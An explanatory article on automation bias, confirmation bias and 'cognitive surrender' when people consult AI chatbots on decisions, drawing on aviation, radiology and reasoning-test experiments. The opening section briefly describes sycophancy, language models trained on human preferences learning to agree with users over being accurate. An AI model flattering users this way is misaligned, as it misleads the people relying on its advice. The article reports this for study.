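# Using AI as a thinking partner: automation bias, echo chambers and human judgement

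## Consulting an AI on a decision, and how to tell whether it helped

An AI model serves as a thinking partner when a person consults it in conversation while still making up their mind. People consult chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude about money, work and, in a few documented cases, government policy. Two biases that psychologists described well before chatbots existed can affect these decisions. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and neglect evidence that contradicts it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, read and weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes. A chatbot can reinforce both, because its reply may repeat the user's own view while appearing to be a second opinion. Experiments can test whether this happens often enough to make decisions worse.

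The AI systems discussed here are large language models, which developers train on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. The models write replies by making such predictions repeatedly. Developers then train them further on people's judgements of which replies are better. People can prefer a reply that agrees with them to one that corrects them, so this training can reward agreement (called sycophancy) as well as accuracy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that training objectives often capture only part of what developers intend.

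### Answers, options and criticism

Suppose a shop owner is leaning towards opening a second shop and asks a model about it. The work she has left to do afterwards depends a good deal on what she asks for.

A shop owner can ask an AI directly whether she should open a second shop. The AI then weighs the considerations for her, and she has to decide whether to believe its answer. To judge that properly, she would have to go over the rent, the local trade and whether anyone else can run the first shop, which is most of the work she hoped to avoid.

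She can instead ask for other ways to use the same money and year of effort. The AI might list longer opening hours, a website, a stall at the weekend market, or leaving things as they are. She still has to compare these options and choose among them. She also has to notice what the list leaves out, which people are not good at doing.

Or she can set out her plan and ask the AI to criticise it. She has already done the reasoning by then, and she has to weigh each objection and either answer it or change the plan. An AI asked for faults will list some whether or not the plan is bad, so a long list of objections is weak evidence against it. A short, gentle list is also weak evidence in the plan's favour, given how developers train these models.

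In practice, it can be hard to tell a request for criticism from a request for reassurance. When a shop owner asks, "I'm thinking of opening a second shop, does that sound sensible?", she appears to be asking for criticism, but her wording also shows the model which answer she would like.

### What officials and the public ask

As prime minister of Sweden, Ulf Kristersson told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* in August 2025 that he used AI tools quite often, if only for a second opinion. Thanh Danh (2025), in *AI in government?*, quotes two of his questions: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" He was requesting options with the first and, provided that his government already had a view, criticism with the second. He was not asking the AI to make the decision in either case. The complaint in the title of PC Gamer's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT* is about who governs,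 which is a fair concern but separate from whether the second opinion improved on the first. We can't judge that from his questions alone, because they don't show what he did with the replies.

Major General William "Hank" Taylor, who commanded the US Eighth Army in South Korea, was vaguer. When a reporter at a media roundtable in October 2025 asked what he used chatbots for, he replied that he and "chat" had become "really close lately", according to U.S. Forces Korea's *Maj. Gen. William D. "Hank" Taylor AUSA Media Roundtable Transcript* (2025). He described asking about individual decision-making and trying to build models to help with personal decisions that also affect his organisation and its readiness. He named no product in that answer and mentioned no command decision that he had left to a chatbot. It is hard to tell whether he wanted answers, options or criticism.

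Han (2026) reports in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* that Senator Tommy Tuberville consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about subjects such as Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes. He wants answers, but he can't easily check them while driving.

South Korean politicians put questions to Gemini during a dispute in October 2026, but they were probably not consulting it on a decision. President Lee Jae Myung had the heads of two investigative agencies attend cabinet meetings, and critics objected that this would compromise the agencies' independence. Lee responded on X under the heading "I asked Gemini". *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) reports that the reply he shared said the objection contradicted the law placing both agencies under the president's authority. Opponents then asked their own questions. Kim Jae-won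 of the People Power Party, the main opposition, asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the agencies' neutrality, and the reply warned that it could create perceptions of compromised independence. Na Kyung-won, of the same party, accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question."

Yet the two replies do not conflict, because Lee's concerned a statute and Kim's concerned public confidence. Both could be correct without settling whether the agency heads should attend. Lee said the next day that he had cited Gemini to show where his critics went wrong, not because he did not know the answer. If so, he had already made up his mind, and advice could not have changed his decision.

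Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) reports, based on a freedom of information request, that neither the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, nor its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had used a chatbot for ministerial business since taking up their posts in September 2025. Kendall's predecessor, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT for policy advice.

Many people consult AI on decisions. More than half of American and British adults have asked generative AI for financial advice, according to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026), which names no survey for the figure. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted messages by what the user wanted. "Asking" messages seek information or advice to support a decision, "doing" messages request a finished piece of work, and "expressing" messages share feelings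 or play a role, according to Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* reports that asking accounted for 49% of messages, doing for 40% and expressing for 11%. The asking category doesn't separate requests for answers, options and criticism, so these shares don't show how many people ever ask a chatbot to disagree with them.

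### Good advice and good use of advice

The quality of an AI's replies may not be enough to judge whether consulting it helps. The research behind MIT Sloan's announcement used something close to this measure, and it is a useful example of how much can be learned that way. Taha Choukhmane and his co-authors had 1,000 participants write prompts describing their situation and asking how much to save and how to invest. They fed these prompts into ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on behalf of simulated people and followed those people's finances from age 22 to 90.

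The advice was mostly sensible. With it, the simulated people saved and invested more in line with the recommendations of standard economic models than real households do, but it handled income shocks and portfolio rebalancing poorly. The replies also raised subjects that users had not. For example, 83% of them discussed liquidity (how easily a person can get at their money), which only 6% of participants had brought up. This gives some support for asking a model for options.

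But the wording of the prompts mattered. With income and investment returns held equal, prompts written by people with low financial literacy produced advice that led to nearly $50,000 (about 4%) less wealth at age 60 than prompts written by people with high literacy. If business advice works the same way, the shop owner who knows least about expanding will get the least useful reply.

The people in the simulation had no opinions of their own and made whatever financial decisions the models recommended. The simulation could therefore measure the advice, but not how someone who already has a view responds to it. To measure that, researchers need to know what the person thought beforehand.

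In the usual experiment, a participant makes a first judgement, receives advice, and then makes a final judgement, generally on a question to which the experimenter knows the answer. A careful experimenter adds a group that gets a second try without advice, because people revise their estimates on reflection anyway. The procedure makes everyone commit to a view before seeing the advice, which could matter a lot because in ordinary use many people open a chatbot before they have formed a view.

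Where the judgement is a number, researchers can calculate the weight on advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves:

weight on advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose the owner expects the second shop to take £100,000 in its first year. The model's estimate is £140,000, and she settles on £130,000. Her weight on advice is (130 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she kept her own figure, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted the model's. The weight is negative when someone moves away from the advice.

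The measure can't capture the effect of advice that agrees with her. If the model's estimate had also been 100, the formula would divide by zero and her weight would be undefined, even though the agreement might leave her much more confident and readier to sign a lease.

A high weight is not necessarily a mistake either. Moving from 100 to 130 cuts her error from 50 to 20 if the shop would take 150, but raises it from 10 to 40 if the shop would take 90. The best weight depends on whose estimates are more accurate. When neither estimate leans systematically high or low and their errors are unrelated, the best weight is the average squared error of her own estimates divided by the sum of hers and the model's. Two equally good sources give 0.5. If the model's average squared error is a quarter of hers, the best weight is 0.8. Unrelated errors are hard to ensure, since the model may have based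 its estimate on figures she typed in.

### Four outcomes and a break-even point

For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to open a shop, researchers record whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it, because an answer can't move partway from yes to no.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
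| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and one's own judgement when the advice is wrong. This can only be assessed over many decisions, because someone who accepts all advice will look discerning whenever the model is right. The informative decisions are those where the person's first judgement differed from the advice, since someone who already agreed did not have to choose between the two.

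The owner will struggle to fill in this table. If she opens the shop, she may wait years to find out whether the advice was right, and even a sound decision can fail through bad luck. If she doesn't open it, she will never find out. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing questions with known answers, but those questions differ somewhat from decisions like hers.

Counting outcomes leads to a piece of arithmetic that shows when an AI helps. Let p be the probability that the AI is right. Let c be the share of questions that users get right when the AI is right, and w the share that they get right when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy with the AI is then

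pc + (1 − p)w

Call their accuracy without any AI b. The AI helps if pc + (1 − p)w is greater than b. Collecting the terms in p turns this into w + p(c − w) > b, and so, as long as c is larger than w,

p > (b − w) / (c − w)

In an invented example, people answer 60% of questions correctly unaided (b = 0.60), 90% when the AI is right (c = 0.90) and 30% when it is wrong (w = 0.30). The break-even point is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.50, so the AI has to be right more than half the time to improve their results. If it is right on 80% of questions, they score 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78, well above their unaided score. If it is right on only 40%, they score 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.54 and would have done better alone.

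The break-even point depends on the user as much as on the AI. Someone who copies every reply has c = 1 and w = 0, so the threshold is b, and the AI must be more accurate than the person to help. Someone who catches more of the AI's errors, so that w rises to 0.45 while c stays at 0.90, gains from an AI that is right only a little more than a third of the time. But if the same wariness makes this person reject good advice, and c drops to 0.70, the threshold rises to 0.60, higher than it was before w rose.

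The formula treats c and w as fixed while p varies, but they may change too. People who find a model reliable may stop checking it, and if w falls from 0.30 to 0.10 in the first example, the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.625. The formula also gives every error the same weight, although the shop owner could lose her savings from a mistaken yes and would miss out on a profit she never sees from a mistaken no.

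An AI's advice can improve a person's decisions without meeting the stricter test of complementarity, which requires the person and the AI together to decide better than either would separately. In the example where the AI is right 80% of the time, users with its advice score 0.78, which is comfortably better than they do without it but just short of the AI alone.

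## Automation bias, or accepting the machine's answer against the evidence

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong output from an automated system without checking it, or despite evidence against it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

The shop owner could make both errors. Suppose a chatbot describes the street she has in mind as busy, and she signs a lease there even though she counted few passers-by on two Saturdays. If the street is quiet, she has made a commission error. She makes an omission error if the chatbot leaves insurance out of its list of costs for a second shop and she forgets it too because the list looked complete. This error doesn't fit in the table of right and wrong advice, because the chatbot gave her no advice about insurance to follow or reject.

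### Eighty students in a flight simulator

Research on automation bias began in aviation. The industry had introduced flight computers partly to reduce human error, and a group of psychologists working with NASA asked whether the computers also led to new kinds of error. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail.

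Eighty undergraduates each flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the correct button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this half that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

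Of the 100 events, the aid dealt correctly with 88, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on another six. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed only 0.18 of them. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although checking the gauges or the map would have shown that each was wrong. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

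Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as a warning about cockpit design. Yet the students with the aid did better overall, giving 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the events that the aid handled properly, but lost about two on the events it missed and about four on its wrong instructions, which the other students never received. These losses from automation bias cancelled around half of the gain. Without them, the students with the aid would have scored about 95.

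The break-even formula also applies to these students. They responded correctly to 94% of events when the aid was right and 47% when it was wrong, while students without an aid responded correctly to 84%. An aid therefore had to be right about 77% of the time to improve their results, and theirs was right 88% of the time.

### Why people don't use the evidence in front of them

The students who followed wrong instructions may not have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and believed the aid instead. The flight experiment can't show which happened, so Skitka's group tried to find out with written scenarios.

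In one experiment, 70 students imagined flying a plane with two engines. The computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down 18 times, and the experimenters varied how reliable they said the computer and the gauges were. A choice scored +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so overall the students favoured neither source. They mostly went with whichever was more reliable. If people weigh both sources fairly when both are in plain view, the students in the simulator had probably not looked at both.

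In two more scenarios, about an overheating car and a nuclear reactor, the students again showed no overall preference for the computer, but this time they favoured whichever source called for action. In the flight experiments, the aid called for action, while the gauges generally implied doing nothing or something else. Some of the commission errors may therefore have come from a preference for action, which has little to do with automation. Weighing both sources fairly is also easier on paper, where the reliability of each is stated and there is no joystick to control at the same time.

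Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in the journal *Human Factors* in 2010 and explained automation bias largely as a matter of attention. People have limited attention and must divide it among their tasks. When a system has been reliable, they can usually attend to something else without harm, so they check it less and less. On this account, people can make a commission error, which means following the system's wrong advice, in several ways. They may not look at the other evidence, they may look without taking it in, or they may take it in and give it too little weight. Only the last requires them to think the machine knows better.

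In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots who flew with computerised displays through simulated flights that gave them chances to make both kinds of error. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. This fits with the idea that people can look at information without taking it in. A pilot with such a memory could honestly report having checked, so asking people whether they checked the AI's answer may be a poor way of finding out.

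Parasuraman and Manzey also connected automation bias to complacency, which means monitoring an automated system so little that one misses failures one would catch when doing the job by hand. They saw the two as overlapping results of the same way of dividing attention, and found both in experts as well as novices. The term "complacency" fits more naturally when someone supervises a machine that runs by itself, such as an autopilot. "Automation bias" better describes the problem for someone asking a chatbot a question, because they have no running process to supervise.

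Trust is a belief or feeling about how far one can rely on a system, whereas automation bias concerns what people do with its output. The simulator students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They trusted it less than its record warranted and still followed most of its wrong instructions. They already knew that the aid could make mistakes, which is roughly what users learn from the notice on a chatbot's screen.

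### Aversion to algorithms and appreciation of them

Other research shows people rejecting good advice from machines, which can seem to contradict the findings on automation bias. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this pattern "algorithm aversion" in 2015. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including mistaken ones, became less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even if they had seen it outperform the human. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite, "algorithm appreciation". Their lay participants gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

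MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* that combined 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants to work out when people prefer AI and when they prefer humans. People tended to prefer AI if they thought it more capable than humans at the task and did not think the decision needed to be tailored to an individual. If either condition failed, they tended to prefer a human. Many patients, for example, would rather have a doctor look for skin cancer even when an AI system is more accurate, because they feel a medical decision should take account of their own circumstances. The preference for AI was more apparent in people's attitudes than in their behaviour.

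This framework's prediction for the shop owner is unclear. Opening a second shop is a personal decision, which should make her prefer human advice. But a chatbot given three paragraphs about her finances and family may seem to take her circumstances into account, unlike the forecasting algorithms in older experiments.

Aversion and appreciation are preferences between advisers. Automation bias concerns the handling of a particular output when there is other evidence to consult, and a person can dislike AI in general and still be prone to it. The owner might refuse a chatbot's opinion of her business because she knows her customers better, and an hour later copy its figure for local rents into her budget without checking. She would risk under-reliance in the morning and over-reliance in the afternoon. (If she picked replies by how well they suited the view she already held, that would be selective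 adherence, which is a different problem.)

### When it is sensible to defer

The main objection to the idea of automation bias is that deferring to a better adviser is rational. Most people take their doctor's word about a prescription without reading the trials. They will occasionally follow a wrong prescription, but they would make more mistakes by choosing their own medicines. If an AI is right more often than its users, deferring to it can be a good policy even though it causes some errors of commission, and an experimenter who counts only those errors will call sensible people biased. The flight experiment gives this objection some support, since the students with the aid had the higher total.

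The objection is right about many everyday questions, and a short calculation shows which. Let e be the probability that the advice is wrong, L the loss from acting on it if it is wrong, and k the cost of checking. If a check would reliably find an error in time to correct it, accepting the advice unchecked is the better policy when

e × L < k

Suppose the owner asks a chatbot to word a notice about holiday opening hours. A 5% chance of a mistake that loses her £20 in sales is an expected loss of £1, so checking the notice against her diary may not be worth the trouble. She then asks whether the lease would let her leave after three years. With the same chance of error and £40,000 at stake, the expected loss is £2,000, so it makes sense to pay a solicitor £500 to read the lease. Even if the solicitor would catch only half of such errors, the check would save £1,000 on average, which is still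 more than the fee.

A model's general accuracy is only a starting point for estimating whether it is right about a particular question. The user often has evidence of her own, which should change her estimate. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions of some kind, her own evidence points to the right answer 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The AI is right and her evidence is misleading in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of all cases, and the reverse happens in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. The AI is therefore right in 18 of every 26 disagreements, or 69%, so she should follow it despite her evidence against it.

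If her own evidence is right 95% of the time, the figures become 4.5% and 9.5%. The AI is then right in only 32% of disagreements, so she should go by her own evidence.

Accepting a machine's answer against the evidence is a bias only when a person gives the evidence less weight than it deserves, or doesn't look at it although looking would take little effort given what is at stake. To demonstrate this bias, an experimenter has to show that people fail to tell good advice from bad when they have the means to do so, not just that they follow some wrong advice.

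The flight experiment comes close to meeting this standard. The students knew that the gauges and the map were always accurate, so any disagreement meant that the aid was wrong. Students with the aid also gained little by leaving the gauges to it, although checking them could have taken attention away from the joystick. Students without an aid had the same joystick task and caught nearly all of the six events that the aid failed to announce. Their tracking was not significantly worse, and they did not rate the work as any harder.

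### Doctors and wrong advice

Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine, because doctors routinely combine advice with their own reading of a case. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) singles out an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest evidence. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a newly developed AI, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions. They made the first ten correct, to give the supposed AI a good reputation, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

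| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 later images, or 70%. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced radiologists would have rated about 62% of those images correctly, so they would have done better by copying every suggestion. They accepted most of the wrong suggestions and rejected some of the right ones, which looks more like a failure to tell them apart than a sensible policy of deferring to a better adviser. The very experienced radiologists would have rated about 71% correctly, roughly the same as the suggestions.

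The size of these drops is a poor guide to what happens in hospitals. As Sánchez points out, systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. The ten correct suggestions at the start also gave the radiologists good reason to rely on the system for a while. The table compares results for correct and incorrect suggestions, so the gap includes any help the radiologists got from the correct ones.

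In an eye-tracking experiment on errors of omission that Sánchez also reviews, ten readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 breast-screening cases with and without prompts from an AI system. On the cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. The readers clearly had the skill to find many of the cancers they missed when using the AI. However, the group was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong.

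Neither experiment used a chatbot, but Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested advice from a large language model in a randomized trial with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Both groups could consult the model's suggestions on six written cases. For one group, the researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions on three of the cases. This group reasoned less accurately, according to Sánchez. The course had not made them immune to bad advice, but it may still have helped. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so it could not show whether the course made a difference.

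The researchers wrote these errors themselves, so the trial tested how physicians respond to wrong advice, not how often a model gives it. Such results therefore can't be dismissed just because current models may make fewer mistakes. A more accurate model would mislead its users less often, unless they also checked its answers less.

Sánchez also describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice harmed the physicians' accuracy to a similar extent in both cases. This counts against the idea that doctors are especially likely to defer to machines, and suggests that part of what is called automation bias may be a general weakness in how people take advice. That weakness would be no less of a problem with chatbots, which people can consult at any hour and on any subject.

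### A clinic where doctors didn't seem to copy

The largest trial here suggests the opposite. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot called PreA at two hospitals in western China. PreA runs on an OpenAI model that they call GPT-4.0 mini. It interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and wrote a report with their history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The analysis covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. The researchers randomly assigned about two-thirds of the patients to use PreA and the rest to see the specialist in the usual way.

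If the specialists had adopted PreA's assessments wholesale, their notes on PreA's patients should have differed from their notes on other patients. Tao and colleagues tested whether an automated classifier could tell the two sets of notes apart. It did little better than chance, with an F1 score of 0.57, where 1 is perfect. They also found no significant differences in any of the five areas they examined, from history-taking to treatment plans. They call these results "compelling evidence against the direct adoption of LLM-generated content".

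Independent raters judged PreA's reports to be more complete and appropriate than the specialists' own notes. This is fairly good evidence that the specialists didn't copy the reports, since copying would probably have shown up in their notes. But the researchers had deliberately made copying awkward by showing the report on the patient's phone, and many of the notes were blank. PreA's diagnoses agreed with the specialist's in about two-thirds of cases and clearly disagreed in only a few per cent. Most of the remaining cases had no note to compare.

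The trial provides much less evidence about the kind of automation bias studied in the mammogram experiment, because the researchers planted no errors in PreA's reports. If PreA usually suggested the diagnosis that the specialist would have reached anyway, specialists who deferred to it would have written similar notes to those who thought the case through. The suggestions did play some part in the specialists' thinking, since 63 of the 111 named the preliminary diagnoses among the features they valued most. To find out whether PreA's mistakes misled anyone, researchers would have to look at the cases in which it was wrong.

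### Expertise, workload and effort

In the mammogram experiment, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the others but still got more than half of those images wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) found a much sharper difference between novice and advanced trainees. They used ChatGPT-4 Turbo to write 15 fictional breast-imaging cases, each with an estimate of cancer risk. Ten radiology residents early in their training and ten advanced residents saw some cases with a sound estimate and others with a deliberately wrong one. Two specialists had agreed on the correct answers beforehand.

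Early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a sound estimate and 45.3% of cases with a wrong one. In cancer cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48% when the estimate was wrong. Advanced residents' accuracy hardly changed across all cases, at 90.7% with a sound estimate and 89.3% with a wrong one.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the early-stage residents' median confidence was 4 in the sound estimates and 3 in the wrong ones, while the advanced residents' medians were 5 and 1. The early-stage residents seem to have had some suspicion that an estimate was wrong but didn't know enough to act on it.

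It's unclear why the advanced residents did so much better than the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment. One possible reason is that the residents judged written descriptions. Someone who knows what the described findings mean can see at once that a low risk estimate doesn't fit them, whereas a mammogram leaves more room for doubt. The difference could also be partly luck, since each group had only ten residents. The residents never judged the cases without an estimate, so some of what the researchers counted as automation bias may have been mistakes the beginners would have made on their own.

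These results also make it harder to say who is biased. A beginner may be unable to tell good advice from bad, even with all the findings on the page. Deferring could be a beginner's best policy on average, even if it leads them to handle half of the cancers wrongly when the advice is bad. People who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject are usually in the same position.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that people become complacent about an automated task when they have several tasks at once and the others draw their attention away from it. Adding a second person doesn't necessarily help. In another simulator experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as students working alone, although both members of each pair were responsible for monitoring the instruments.

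Even a little extra effort can make people less likely to correct the machine. *Bias in the Loop*, in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, reports an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked whether an AI had extracted the right figures from tables in companies' greenhouse gas reports. They could accept each figure or flag it as wrong. Participants who also had to type in the correct figure when they flagged one made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag it.

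That roughly fits the rational-deference argument, since people have less reason to look for an error when correcting it takes more effort. But if the argument holds, people should also check more carefully when they have more to gain from being right, and a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small to matter, but Mosier and colleagues had a similar result with their pilots. Making the pilots accountable as part of the experiment did not significantly change their performance, although those who said they felt accountable double-checked more often and made fewer errors. People in these experiments seem to have responded more to the effort required than to stakes imposed by someone else.

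The early accuracy of the AI also had no meaningful effect in *Bias in the Loop*. The researchers gave one group only correct suggestions in the first three tables and the other group only wrong ones, and the two groups then performed about equally well. This is surprising if reliable systems make people careless. But three tables is a short history compared with a year of using the same chatbot every day.

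Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than anything else the researchers measured, including demographic factors. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while those who favoured automation accepted more wrong figures. The researchers did not assign these attitudes, so the sceptics may have done better because they were more careful people. The benefit of scepticism should also depend on the task. In this study, participants could quickly check the AI's figure against the table. When sceptics can't check an answer, they will usually be wrong to reject it if the AI is usually right.

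## When the AI's answer replaces the user's own reasoning

The students in the flight simulator could have checked the aid against their gauges, and the radiologists could have looked at the mammogram again. But someone who asks a chatbot to reason about a problem often has only her own reasoning to check the reply against, and if she reads the reply first, she may never work through the problem herself.

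In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's output as one's own judgement with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a mental task to a tool but keeps control of the reasoning. Both ideas are part of their Tri-System Theory, a proposal about how people think when an AI is always available.

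### A third system

Many psychologists divide thinking into two kinds, a distinction Daniel Kahneman made famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. System 1 is quick and intuitive, and most adults use it to add two and two. System 2 is slow and takes effort, and most adults need it to multiply 1,347 by 12. On a common version of the theory, people rely on System 1 and start to deliberate only when they notice a conflict or feel unsure.

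Shaw and Nave add System 3, which is reasoning that an AI does outside the person's head. Nave explains in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026) that it has features of the other two. It takes hardly any effort, like intuition, but its output looks analytical. A person could therefore accept a fluent reply before feeling the doubt that would have made her think. An AI can also prompt her to think more, for example by pointing out a contradiction that makes her reconsider her first impression.

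### A calculator, a map and a shop

The shop owner multiplies a monthly rent of £1,800 by 36 on a calculator and gets £64,800. She probably accepts the figure without checking it, but using a calculator is still a standard example of offloading. It counts as offloading because she decided to work out three years' rent, and she will decide what the total means for her plan. Nave makes the same point about calculators in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), saying that human reasoning "stays in charge". Whether something is surrender therefore depends not only on whether she checks the answer but also on how much of the question she has handed over.

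Map applications are harder to classify. Shaw and Nave mention following Google Maps through unfamiliar streets when they introduce surrender, but they also give GPS navigation as an example of offloading. Either classification can be right. If the owner uses a map application to reach the empty shop, she has chosen the destination and left the route to the software. She keeps control as long as she watches the road and would turn back at a flooded street. In his call with The Capitol Forum, Nave compared surrender to a driver following GPS directions into a lake.

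Suppose she then asks a chatbot whether to open the second shop, it recommends opening, and she signs the lease without considering why. This is clearly surrender, because she has handed over the decision itself. If she had asked only for typical rents and staff costs and weighed them up herself, it would have been offloading. But she might also read the chatbot's four reasons, find them convincing and sign. She would then have done some thinking, but only about reasons the chatbot selected. Someone who saw only the signed lease couldn't tell which of these had happened.

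It is also unclear whether people can surrender knowingly. In Nave's description for Wharton Executive Education, the person adopts the AI's decision without recognising that she has handed it over. Yet he told The Capitol Forum that policy shouldn't interfere with somebody who wants to surrender and takes responsibility for it. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), which applies the idea to software teams, also allows for intentional surrender. Deliberate deference can be sensible, so it seems useful to distinguish it from unwitting surrender.

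### Right and wrong answers on a reasoning test

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants. They used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with an obvious answer that is wrong. In the original test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents. Many people answer 10 cents, though they could easily check that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

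In the first experiment, 121 people answered alone and 238 could use or ignore a ChatGPT window running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give the right answer to some questions and the obvious but wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Participants could talk to it normally about anything else.

People given a chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone answered 45.8% of questions correctly. Those with the chatbot scored 71.0% on questions where its answer was right and 31.5% on questions where it was wrong. Both scores include questions on which they never opened the chat.

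The figure of 79.8% overstates the chatbot's harm. People working alone got over half of the questions wrong, generally by giving the same obvious answer that the chatbot gave when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points on the questions it got wrong, and participants consulted it on 52.8% of those questions. If it had no effect when they didn't consult it, it lowered accuracy by 14.3 / 0.528, or about 27 points, when they did. So of every 80 wrong answers that participants followed, roughly 27 replaced a right answer, and participants would probably have got the other 53 wrong without the chatbot.

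Shaw and Nave count every wrong chatbot answer that a participant followed as surrender. Across the three experiments combined, participants surrendered by this measure in 73.2% of consultations where the chatbot was wrong. In another 19.7%, they rejected the answer and found the right one, which Shaw and Nave count as offloading. In the rest, they rejected the answer but were still wrong. Surrender and offloading are defined by how people think, but the researchers classified participants by what they answered. A participant who worked on a puzzle, reached the obvious wrong answer and then saw the chatbot agree would count as having surrendered. The researchers can't distinguish this participant from someone who copied the chatbot, because they didn't ask for an answer before the consultation.

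Another experiment found a similar gap between following good advice and resisting bad advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who saw an AI's prediction with an explanation from a language model agreed with 84.2% of correct predictions but recovered from only 16.2% of wrong ones. Those who instead saw the AI's estimated probability recovered from 37.5%. The differences between these displays were not statistically significant, so the probabilities may not have helped.

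Some people were much more likely than others to follow wrong answers. In Shaw and Nave's pooled data, each one-standard-deviation increase in trust in AI was associated with more than four times the odds of surrender rather than offloading. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking (a trait called need for cognition), were better at rejecting wrong answers. Among the traits in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), low need for cognition also had the clearest link with being persuaded. These links don't show that the traits themselves caused the differences.

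### Time limits, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, 485 people had the chatbot on every question except one, which served as a baseline. About half of them had only 30 seconds per question. On the baseline question, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%.

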